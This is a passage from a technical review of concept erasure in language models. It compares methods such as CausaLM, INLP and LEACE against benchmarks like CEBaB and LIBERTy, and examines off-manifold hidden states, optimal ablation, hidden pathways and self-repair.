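- **L2 distance** is the straight-line distance between the two effects, so it depends on both direction and size. It is also 0.46 here.

### Retraining a model to forget

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, used edited texts to check a method that retrains BERT to forget a concept. Their training loss was

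L = L_words + L_sentences + L_control − λL_target.

The first two terms are the errors on BERT's usual training tasks, predicting masked words and predicting whether one sentence follows another. L_target is the error of a classifier that tries to predict the unwanted concept, and the minus sign means that BERT is trained to make that error larger. L_control is the error in predicting a second concept that BERT should keep, such as race when the researchers want to remove gender. λ sets how strongly the training favors removing the unwanted concept.

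The researchers then trained one classifier on the original BERT and another on the retrained one, and compared their predictions. Both classifiers had to identify the mood in generated sentences such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym". To get the reference values, the researchers changed "Sara" and "she" to "Dan" and "he" for gender, and "Sara" to "Nia" for race. They also varied how strongly gender or race correlated with mood in the data.

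This table shows the average effect on the mood classifier. Each effect is the sum of the absolute changes in probability across all the moods, so it can be at most 2.

| Concept | Correlation with mood | Edited text | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 |
| Gender | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
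| Race | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 |
| Race | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were never off by more than 0.04, while INLP overestimated every effect. In the first version of the data, INLP's estimate for race (0.591) was almost twice its estimate for gender, although changing the race in the text had about a sixth of the effect of changing the gender. Since the classifier hardly reacted to a different race, most of INLP's race estimate probably comes from damage to other information. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP overestimates because it doesn't protect control concepts. For gender, the overestimate is nearly the same in all three versions (0.22 to 0.23), which would fit a fixed amount of unrelated damage.

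CausaLM's estimates for gender were slightly above the reference value, but some of this close agreement may be luck. Making a model forget gender is a different change from replacing "Sara" with "Dan" in the text. If the retrained model treated everyone as halfway between the two, a perfect estimate would be about half the reference value. The predictions of two separately trained classifiers will also differ a little for reasons unrelated to gender, and a sum of absolute changes includes all of those differences.

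The generated sentences also made the task easier, because the researchers knew which other concept to protect. In a test on real product and film reviews, they deleted every adjective to get the reference value, and CausaLM's estimate was again close to it (0.385 against 0.397 in the version with the least correlation). They could not run the same check for a review's topic, because nobody can delete the topic without changing the rest of the review.

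### Reviews edited by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) built a larger test from real text. The researchers took 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to change what each one said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. An editor might turn "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" into "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", or remove the mention of lobster. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other people checked each edit, and in 99% of cases a majority agreed that it made the intended change.

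The researchers trained BERT to predict a review's star rating and compared several ways of estimating the effect of each edit. A simple matching baseline did best overall. To estimate how making a review critical of the food would change the prediction, it finds another original review that criticizes the food and otherwise has the same labels, then subtracts the model's prediction for the first review from its prediction for the second.

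INLP tied for the best score on direction but did worse on size. One reason is that erasure can estimate the effect of removing an opinion but not of reversing it. On average, changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars, while removing the criticism raised it by 1.00. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing the criticism would therefore be only about half the effect of reversing it.

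CausaLM, which trains a new model, did not repeat its earlier success and scored worse than the matching baseline. Abraham and colleagues suggest that it helps to stay close to the original model, as INLP and the baseline do.

Guerner and colleagues later set the concept's value instead of erasing it, as they had done for verb number. Here they took the concept component from reviews with the desired value, such as good food. The table gives errors for three models trained to predict ratings of one to five stars. Direction error is cosine distance and size error is norm difference, so lower is better for both. The last row gives the best score any other method had achieved on each measure.

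| Method | BERT, direction | BERT, size | GPT-2, direction | GPT-2, size | RoBERTa, direction | RoBERTa, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, erased | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| INLP, value set | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| LEACE, erased | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| LEACE, value set | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Best other method | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

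Setting the value improved both measures in BERT and RoBERTa, and both erasers then estimated direction better than every other method. This is not surprising, since the edit now depends on whether the food is supposed to become good or bad. But the other methods still estimated size better. In GPT-2, the cosine distance was about 1, so the estimates carried almost no information about direction, and setting the value hardly helped.

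### Texts generated from a known process

*LIBERTy*, published in January 2026, replaces human editors with a process that its researchers specified themselves. One of its three datasets consists of posts in which patients describe their symptoms, and the model has to identify the disease. The researchers generate a pair of posts as follows:

1. Draw a disease at random, then use a set of equations with random noise to decide how strong each symptom is.
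2. Give GPT-4o these values, a description of the patient and an outline based on a real forum post, and have it write the text.
3. Change one symptom, keep the noise the same, and recalculate any symptoms that depend on it.
4. Have GPT-4o write the text again from the new values, with the same patient and outline. It always chooses the most probable next token, so chance plays no part in the difference.

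The other two datasets concern job applications and violence against nurses. The researchers did not use LEACE on these because they took erasure to mean that a concept is absent, which is possible for a symptom such as fever but not for an applicant's age or race. Even for symptoms, LEACE does not produce absence, because it equalizes the class means and so yields an average patient rather than a healthy one.

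*LIBERTy* reports an error that averages the three distances. Across the three models it was tested on, LEACE had a mean error of 0.65, the worst of seven methods. The best, a matching method that uses a model trained on the task to find similar texts, had an error of 0.29 on the same models. LEACE's error ranged from 0.46 on T5, where it beat two other methods, to 0.87 on Qwen-2.5.

A second measure is how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a given text. LEACE did so 46% of the time, about as often as guessing would. It did somewhat better at ranking the seven symptoms by overall importance, ordering 13 of the 21 possible pairs correctly on average, which placed it fifth of eight methods.

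The way the researchers applied LEACE may explain some of these poor results. According to *LIBERTy*, they fitted the erasers to hidden states from the last layer but applied them to the initial word vectors. If so, we can learn little from the scores about what LEACE can do. Also, some of the text changes presumably made a symptom stronger or added one, which erasure cannot represent.

### How good is the reference value?

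An edited text can differ from the original in more than the concept. Many edits in CEBaB were substantial, and some replaced most of the review. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) points out that nobody observes the true counterfactual text, so an edited text can only approximate it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) says that such texts usually reflect human judgments about a concept rather than how the language model generates text.

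Generated texts have the same problem. One of *LIBERTy*'s examples is meant to change only a job applicant's socioeconomic background, from low to medium. But the new application also says that the applicant has led teams, which the original does not mention. A hiring model might respond to the leadership experience instead. When people checked the job applications, they found only 84.7% of the intended concept values in the text.

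Some differences between the erasure estimate and the reference value are deliberate. In the disease dataset, light sensitivity makes headaches more likely, so a post with stronger light sensitivity may also describe a worse headache. The reference value includes the effect of both symptoms, so even an eraser that perfectly removed only light sensitivity would give a different estimate.

The choice of reference can also change which method looks best. Having a language model rewrite the text gave the best estimates on CEBaB in an earlier study, but it was one of the weakest methods on *LIBERTy*. *LIBERTy* argues that CEBaB favors methods that edit text the way people do. *LIBERTy* may similarly favor matching, because the matched texts come from the same process as the reference texts, whereas the rewrites come from a different language model.

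Even with a perfect pair of texts, the effect of changing the text differs from the effect of erasure. Changing the text changes everything the model computes from it, while erasure removes one encoding at one or more layers. Suppose that changing the food from bad to good raises a predicted rating by 1.9 stars. Of this, 0.5 comes from a linear encoding of food quality, and the other 1.4 from words such as "terrible" and "delicious" by routes that bypass that encoding. An erasure estimate of 0.5 stars would have a large error on CEBaB, even though it correctly measured how much the model uses the encoding.

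A method can also have a low error without finding the right encoding. The matching methods that did best on CEBaB and *LIBERTy* estimate a model's response to one text from its responses to others, so they can be accurate without identifying any of the representations behind those responses.

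## Does erasure create hidden states the model never produces?

Erasure probably creates hidden states the model never produces, at least for concepts a probe can read almost perfectly. To erase grammatical number, an eraser moves singular and plural nouns to a shared value, and there may be no real noun near that value. The model's later layers then receive states they never received in training. If performance falls, the cause may be the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of number. Most of the direct evidence comes from other kinds of edit, so it is unclear how serious the problem is for erasure.

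### The gap between singular and plural

The hidden states a model computes from real text occupy only part of the space available to them. Researchers call this part the manifold and describe hidden states outside it as off-manifold.

Suppose singular and plural nouns are equally common, and their components along the number direction follow normal distributions centered on −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Erasure sets every noun's component to 0, but before erasure only 0.09% of all nouns lie within 0.1 of 0, compared with about 4% within 0.1 of +3.

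A probe that used this direction would be right 99.9% of the time. If the centers were −0.5 and +0.5 instead, the probe would be right only 69% of the time, and 0 would be the most common value. The risk is therefore greatest for the concepts that probes detect most accurately. Lasri and colleagues could predict grammatical number from BERT's representations of subject nouns almost perfectly at every layer, so number is probably closer to the first case.

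The gap also has a linguistic explanation. Every subject noun in an English sentence is singular or plural, so text contains no examples of a subject without number. The closest case is a noun like "sheep", which still has a number even when the reader can't tell which until the verb. Other concepts do have a neutral value. Many reviews, for example, are neither positive nor negative, so a hidden state without sentiment may resemble one the model often produces.

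When there is no neutral value, the model may treat the erased state as one of the ordinary values. Solinsky and Pakhomov's evidence that some models default to the singular suggests that this happens with grammatical number. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports a similar result for output language. When a small Qwen model was writing in Chinese, removing the language component at the last layer made it switch mostly to English, and the share of Chinese characters fell from 0.890 to 0.176. Removing the component in early or middle layers changed little. The paper interprets the switch as a fallback to English, not as proof that the model needs the component to represent language.

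### Zero, the mean or a sampled value

An eraser that removes a direction w has to leave some value in its place. The general form is

h′ = h − (h · w)w + cw,

where c is the replacement value. Plain projection uses c = 0. Any other constant erases the concept just as completely, because adding the same vector to every hidden state doesn't help a linear probe tell the classes apart. It can make a large difference to the rest of the model, which stays frozen.

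Zero is an arbitrary value for a model's activations, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out about switching off components. Suppose the component along w averages 7 for plural nouns and 5 for singular ones. Setting it to the overall mean of 6 removes only the difference of 2, while setting it to 0 also removes an offset of about 6 that all nouns share. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same distinction for attention heads. Replacing a head's output with its average removes only the variation in that output, while replacing it with zero removes the average too. LEACE preserves the overall mean of the hidden states, which is one of its advantages over plain projection.

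How much this matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) switched off the 1% of units most involved in each of many grammatical phenomena, once by setting them to zero and once by setting them to an average value. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the two methods' accuracy losses were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999) because the average was close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero. Karvonen and Marks likewise found that setting values to zero damaged Gemma-3 models, so they had to use a midpoint instead.

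But the mean is not always a safe choice. In the example with centers at −3 and +3, the overall mean is 0, in the middle of the gap. If 80% of the nouns were singular, the mean would be −1.8, closer to the singular nouns. Later layers might then treat every noun as probably singular.

A third option is to draw c at random from the values of other nouns. Every value of c then occurs in real text, though perhaps never with the rest of the hidden state. But half of the nouns now have the wrong number rather than no number.

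Suppose a model normally gives the correct verb a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.11. With a truly neutral c, it gives "is" and "are" 0.5 each, and the loss is 0.69. With a sampled c, it gives the correct verb 0.9 half of the time and 0.1 otherwise, and the loss is 1.20. If c is a constant that the model treats as singular, the loss is also 1.20, because the model gives the correct verb 0.9 for singular nouns and 0.1 for plural ones. All three edits remove the same information, but the neutral c raises the loss by 0.59 and the other two raise it by 1.10.

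### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the model was using. Spoofing is the harm the replacement value itself causes, either because the model treats the input as a different one or because the value conflicts with the rest of the hidden state in a way that never happened in training. To find out how much the model relied on the information, an experimenter should measure only deletion.

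Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)),

where M(x) is the model's normal output for input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component set to a, and L measures how much the two differ. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson usually start from the component's average and adjust it by gradient descent.

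No replacement that ignores the input can do less harm than a*. A random replacement's average loss is an average of the losses from constants, so it cannot be lower than the loss from a*, the best constant. Any harm beyond that of a* must be spoofing. In the verb example, spoofing would account for 0.51 of the 1.10 that sampling adds to the loss.

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". They replaced the output of one attention head or feed-forward block at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as replacing the output with zeros, 17.7% as much as using sampled values, and 33.0% as much as using the mean. So even with the mean, about two-thirds of a typical component's apparent importance came from the replacement value.

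Replacing a component's whole output is a bigger change than removing one direction from a hidden state, so spoofing may account for less of the damage in an erasure experiment. But the definition also covers single directions, and an experimenter could choose c the same way. Even then, Li and Janson acknowledge that every possible value may give the model some information, in which case some spoofing will remain.

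### Divergence in other kinds of edit

The broadest study of off-manifold states is by Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They begin with a proof about patching individual coordinates. Suppose the natural hidden states of one class fill a disc of radius r around a center. Take one state at (r, 0) from the center and another at (0, r), both on the edge. A patch that combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the center is

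√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r,

so the new state is outside the disc. The general version says that a region is safe from this only if it contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. Among convex regions, only boxes aligned with the axes qualify.

The proof does not carry over directly to erasure, because setting the first coordinate of every state to the center's value keeps them all inside the disc. For a single class with a rounded shape, erasing toward the mean is therefore safer than patching. Erasure is risky mainly when there are two or more separate classes and the value that every state is set to lies between them.

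Grant and colleagues then tested three methods in Llama-based models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two class averages; reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder; and distributed alignment search, which Tigges and colleagues used to find a sentiment direction. Grant and colleagues compared edited and natural states by the earth mover's distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. All three methods produced states farther from the natural ones than a second natural sample was. None of the three is erasure, but it is reasonable to infer that the result extends to erasure, because mean projection, an erasure method, uses the same direction as mean-difference patching.

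A divergent state can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, any change v for which Wv = 0 has no effect on the result. An edit that turns 2 into 5 can also be harmless if the model uses only the number's sign. Grant and colleagues call divergence "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. Such divergence undermines a claim about how the model normally produces an output, but not a claim that a direction can control it.

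### A network small enough to check by hand

Grant and colleagues illustrate a hidden pathway with a network that has four inputs and three hidden units:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The score is the sum of the three units' outputs, and a positive score means class A. Class A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5. Class B also has two, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both score 0. The third unit outputs 0 for all four states.

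The difference between the class averages is d = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding d to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stay at 0, but the third becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the network chooses class A. This flip depends entirely on a unit that no natural input activates, but an experimenter would still conclude that d carries the information the network uses to recognize A. Adding d to the second B state also flips the network's choice, but through the first unit, which one of the natural A states activates.

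Grant and colleagues did not try erasure on this network, but its effect is easy to calculate. Projecting out d subtracts (h · d)/0.75 times d from each state h, where 0.75 is the squared length of d. For the second B state, h · d is −0.5, so projection adds two-thirds of d and gives (0.33, 0.33, 1, 0.67). The first unit is then 0.25 + 0.083 + 0.333 − 0.5 = 0.167, and the network classifies the state as A. The table gives the scores for all four states under this projection, projection that keeps the overall mean, and LEACE.

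| State | No edit | d added | Projected to zero | Projected to the mean | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | – | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | – | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.208 | 0.125 |

All three erasers make the class averages equal, so no linear probe can beat guessing. All three also turn one B into an A. If the network had only lost evidence for class A, the B states would have stayed at 0. Erasure instead moved the second B state partway toward A, which activated the first unit. The mean was no better than zero as a replacement value here. The third unit stayed inactive in every erased state, so a search for newly active units would have missed the problem.

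Grant and colleagues suggest a safeguard that also has a problem in this network. It moves an edited state to the nearest weighted average of natural states from the intended class. Both patched B states then move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so neither flips any more. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original effect came from divergence. But that point is the exact average of the two natural A states, and the network assigns it to class B, so an average of natural states need not behave like any of them. The safeguard also cancels the flip that went through a naturally active unit.

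A hidden pathway can also have delayed effects. When the network is extended with a third class, C, and an extra input from context, it classifies the first patched B state as A while the extra input is low, but as C when that input is 0.9. It still classifies natural states as A or B at 0.9. An edit that looks harmless on one set of prompts can therefore change the answer on another.

### How often do hidden pathways matter?

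Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence. Liu and Chen (2026) built a test for this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so switching them off showed which edits had depended on them. The tasks were verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she".

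Distance from natural states was a poor way to detect misleading edits. Liu and Chen scored several distance measures on how well they identified edits that produced the right answer through a planted pathway, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, so these misleading edits were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

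Their own method looks at what happens in later layers:

1. Run natural prompts and record the normal range of each later neuron for each answer.
2. Run the model with the edited hidden state and note its answer.
3. Run it again, forcing the later neurons to stay within their normal ranges for that answer.
4. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

This scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. In the unmodified models, hardly any successful patches failed the test. With whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary alignment search, at most 0.8% of successes lost more than a typical natural preference. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the main directions, where about 30% of successes on verb agreement failed.

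This is fairly reassuring for patching, but the test misses unnatural combinations of neuron values that are each within their normal range. When Liu and Chen planted pathways of that kind, the same threshold detected at most 2.6% of the misleading successes. The erasure example is of this kind, because the first unit's value of 0.167 is well within its range for class A.

Liu and Chen did not test erasure, but their method could be adapted to it. If accuracy recovered when the later neurons stayed within their normal ranges, much of the accuracy lost to erasure would have come from abnormal activity rather than missing information. Their results also suggest caution about directions found by optimizing the effect on the output, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways had effects visible in single neurons, 81 to 100 percent of alignment search's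 successes relied on those pathways.

### Are random directions a fair control?

Removing a few random directions is usually too weak a control for a small edit. These directions carry so little of the hidden states' variance that removing them barely changes the states, so the control can't show what happens when an edit moves the states outside the range the model normally produces.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one direction at all 80 layers of a model to test whether an unwanted behavior depended on it. When it removed a random direction instead, as a control, the behavior occurred in 19 and 23 of 50 responses in two halves of the data, compared with 21 and 23 with no edit. The control did change the wording of most responses, but it leaves open whether removing another direction with as much variance as the original one would also have suppressed the behavior.

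The direction of a change matters as well as its size. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared directions by adding vectors of equal length to GPT-2 Small's hidden states. Uniformly random vectors changed the model's predictions less than random vectors matched to the variances and correlations of real hidden states. Differences between two real hidden states had about the same effect as the matched vectors. Uniformly random vectors also had less effect than every group of sparse-autoencoder features tested, even though the researchers picked features at random and used only ones that were inactive in the text. Almost any meaningful direction would therefore change predictions more than a uniformly random one, even if it had nothing to do with the task.

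*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that moving along a uniformly random direction might disrupt the model more than moving along a learned feature would, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to the directions in which natural states vary. Lee and Heimersheim's results for GPT-2 go against this, but other models could differ. The paper's remedy is to use 20 other features from the same autoencoder as controls, with edits of the same size at the same positions. This works whether or not random directions are more disruptive.

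For erasure, matching the variance, as Jiang did, is better than matching only how many directions are erased, but it still doesn't reproduce the gap between the two centers. In the example with centers at −3 and +3, the number direction has a variance of 10. A control direction with the same variance might have a single peak at 0. Setting its component to 0 would move hidden states about as far but leave them at the most common value. A closer match would be another concept that has two well-separated values and is irrelevant to the task. For example, to test whether a model uses number, one could erase tense from the same tokens in sentences where tense does not affect the answer.

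### Measuring divergence under erasure

An experimenter can at least report how unusual the edited states are. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reported the similarity between BERT's hidden states before and after erasure, but this measures how much the edit changed each state, not how far the result is from natural states. In the number example, erasure moves a typical plural noun's hidden state 3 units, into the gap between singular and plural nouns. Turning the noun singular would move its state 6 units, but the state would end up among those of real singular nouns.

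Edited states should therefore be compared with the natural variation among unedited ones, as in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which checked three other kinds of edit in Gemma 3. The cosine similarity between original and edited states was always above 0.99, and the edits changed vector length by no more than 10%. The paper concludes that the edited states stayed within the natural range. But cosine similarity may be too insensitive to show this. Two natural states at the same position usually had a similarity between 0.997 and 1.000, so they must share a large common component, which can hide big differences along a single direction.

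To test whether erased states are off-manifold, one could measure the distance from each erased state to its nearest natural neighbors and compare it with the same distance for natural states held out from the comparison set. Without such measurements, the evidence is mostly indirect. For example, scrubbing raised the losses of some Pythia models above the frequency baseline.

### Keeping edits close to natural states

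Grant and colleagues trained alignment search with an added penalty that pulls each edited state toward the average of natural states that have the intended value. With a small penalty, the edited states moved closer to natural ones and the edits worked as well as before. The penalty has no obvious equivalent for erasing number, because there are no natural nouns without number whose states could be averaged.

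Other methods try to learn the shape of the manifold. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that hidden states encoding a model's estimate of a distribution's mean lie along a curve. Moving a state in a straight line between two points on the curve led to predictions that fit no distribution of the intended kind, while following the curve gave much better predictions. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on hidden states. The diffusion model can then move an edited state back toward the ones the language model normally produces.

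*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) applies the idea to erasure. The method repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and edits each hidden state to make the concept harder to predict. For each edit, it finds the natural states nearest to that hidden state, keeps only the part of the edit along the directions in which those neighbors vary most, and limits each step to a tenth of their average distance.

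They tested it on the middle layers of 13 language models with three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy. The best version first applies LEACE and a second linear edit. When edits could lower accuracy on a control concept, such as profession when erasing gender, by at most 3 percentage points, this version left nonlinear probes no better than the majority baseline on average. A version without the manifold constraint left the probes 9.8 points above that baseline. That version also stayed within the 3-point limit in only 30 of the 39 combinations of model and concept, compared with 37 for the constrained version.

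These results suggest that following the manifold protects other information, although the unconstrained version also differed in using one step size for every state instead of adapting it. More importantly for causal claims, Avitan and colleagues tested the edited states only with probes. They did not report how far the states ended up from natural ones, or run them through the rest of the language model. Many small steps could still carry a state into a gap, and the initial LEACE edit could already put it there.

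An edit could in principle erase number and still produce only natural states. Saillenfest defines perfect erasure as giving every class the same distribution of edited states, but doesn't require that distribution to lie between the classes. The edit could therefore leave the states of plural nouns unchanged and replace the state of every singular noun with that of its plural. No probe could recover the original number, and every state would resemble that of a real plural noun. A model that relied on number would choose "are" every time. Its average accuracy would fall to 50%, as it would for a model that defaults to the singular, so the experimenter would have to report accuracy separately for singular and plural subjects.

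## What does it mean when erasure changes nothing?

When erasure changes nothing, the model may not use the concept, but there are at least five other explanations. The eraser may have left a usable trace, later layers may have rebuilt the concept, or other components may have compensated for its loss. The concept may also have done its work before the edit, or the measure of behavior may have been too coarse. Researchers can check each explanation separately:

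| Explanation | What to try | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A usable trace remains | Erase nonlinear information too | Behavior now changes |
| Later layers rebuilt the concept | Train new probes on later layers, then scrub every layer | The concept reappears, and scrubbing changes behavior |
| Other components compensated | Hold those components at their normal outputs | Behavior gets worse |
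| The concept had done its work | Erase it at earlier layers and other tokens | Behavior changes there |
| The measure was too coarse | Use loss or KL divergence, or a task that needs the concept | A difference appears |
| The model does not use the concept | All of the above | Nothing changes |

Showing that a model does not use a concept takes the most work, because it requires ruling out every other explanation for the null result. It helps to have a positive control, a case where the model is already known to need the concept, such as grammatical number in verb agreement. If the same eraser has a clear effect there, it is probably strong enough for its null results elsewhere to be informative.

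### Traces that a linear eraser leaves

LEACE gives every class the same average hidden state, but the classes can still differ in other ways. Suppose one coordinate, x, is 0 for every singular noun and either +1 or −1, equally often, for plural nouns. Both classes average 0, so LEACE doesn't change the coordinate, and a linear probe trained to minimize cross-entropy learns nothing from it. But a small neural network can compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is 0 for singular nouns and 1 for plural ones. A language model's later layers contain similar nonlinear units, so they could in principle also use this coordinate to tell singular from plural nouns.

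These traces can be large. When Avitan and colleagues tested 13 language models, the average accuracy of nonlinear probes was still about 19 points above the majority baseline after LEACE and 14 to 16 points above it after INLP. The size of the trace depended on the concept, and they report that linear erasure was enough for sycophancy.

Linear information about a concept can also survive erasure within parts of the data. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trained separate probes on each class of the main task and found that a concept could be hard to predict overall but easier within a class, as in the earlier example of nurses and surgeons.

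A new probe may detect a trace of the concept after erasure even if the model cannot use that trace. The probe is trained to find it, but the model's weights are fixed, so the trace can affect the model's behavior only if those weights already use it. The more direct test is to remove the trace as well and see whether behavior changes.

In July 2025, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* described removing nonlinear information as largely an open problem, but several new methods have appeared since. In 2026, the research group d_model reported that AI agents had invented erasers that beat LEACE against nonlinear probes with equally surgical edits. In a comment on that post, a reader described the kind of test such erasers make possible. The reader first removed the average differences between two structural classes from a protein model's hidden states. A further edit, aimed at differences in the classes'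 shape, lowered the likelihood of the correct amino acid by 2%. This suggests the model was using nonlinear information, although the reader doesn't mention a control for general damage.

If behavior stayed the same after a nonlinear eraser had removed the concept, a leftover trace of the concept would be a much less likely explanation. But the edited state has to fit back into the model. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduced one such eraser, Obliviator. Avitan and colleagues point out that its output may not fit, because it can return a vector of a different length.

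The eraser in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* turns the hidden state into a code without the concept, but its decoder needs a value for the concept to turn that code back into a hidden state, so it is better suited to changing a concept than to removing it. Its guarantee of removing the concept and keeping everything else also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else, which is rarely true of language.

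Nonlinear erasers can also remove more of the other useful information along with the concept than linear ones do. Using them would make a null result more convincing, but it would also make a drop in performance harder to interpret.

### Concepts that come back in later layers

To test whether BERT could rebuild an erased concept, Elazar and colleagues erased the concept at one layer and trained new probes on every later layer. When the words were visible, the probes could largely recover coarse part of speech after erasure at any of the first seven layers, with accuracy only 5.72 to 12.69 points below normal. After erasure in the upper layers, their accuracy was 16.57 to 46.39 points below normal.

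When the words were masked, the pattern reversed, and part of speech was harder to recover after erasure in the lower layers. After erasure at layer 2, probes on the later layers scored only 32.7% to 42.1%, compared with 31.76% for always guessing the most common tag.

Elazar and colleagues leave the reason for this difference to further research. One possibility is that later layers can recover a visible word's part of speech if the eraser leaves enough information to identify the word, because a word usually indicates its part of speech. For a masked word, BERT has to infer the part of speech from context, and the early layers may do some of that work in a way that later layers cannot repeat.

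Recovery may also explain why erasure affected word prediction more at some layers than at others. When the words were visible, erasure had its largest effect at layer 11, which left BERT only one layer to rebuild the concept. When the words were masked, erasure had a large effect around layer 3, in the part of the network where it was hardest to undo. A weak effect at an early layer when the words are visible is therefore poor evidence that later layers did not need part of speech.

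If erasing a concept at one layer changes nothing, but concept scrubbing, which erases it at every layer, lowers performance by more than a matched control does, the model was probably rebuilding the concept and using it. Finding that the model rebuilt the concept isn't enough on its own to show that the model used it.

### Components that compensate

A model can also behave the same without rebuilding the concept, if other components compensate for what the edit removed. Researchers call this self-repair. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that remove attention heads or whole layers, so it applies to concept erasure only indirectly.

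In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they measured how much each attention layer's output directly raised the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with outputs from other prompts and let the later layers recompute their outputs.

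Removing a layer often lowered the top answer's score by less than the layer had directly contributed. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lowered the score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that had added 2 points would have lowered the score by only about 0.6. Compensation was most closely related to the size of the direct contribution at layer 23, where that size accounted for 92% of the variance in compensation.

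Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes removing the head raised the score.

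Some of this repair comes from the final normalization step, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output often makes the hidden state smaller, so the division amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they warn that the figure is imprecise. Another part comes from a few neurons that normally cancel some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

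Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that opposition of this kind explains self-repair in general. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons and measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the right answer. They fitted the formula

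contribution = a + γλ,

where λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for the midpoint between true and false, and −1 for the opposite signal. If a = 0.1 and γ = −0.4, the contribution is −0.3 normally and 0.1 at the midpoint. The component seems to come to the rescue, although it is following the same rule throughout.

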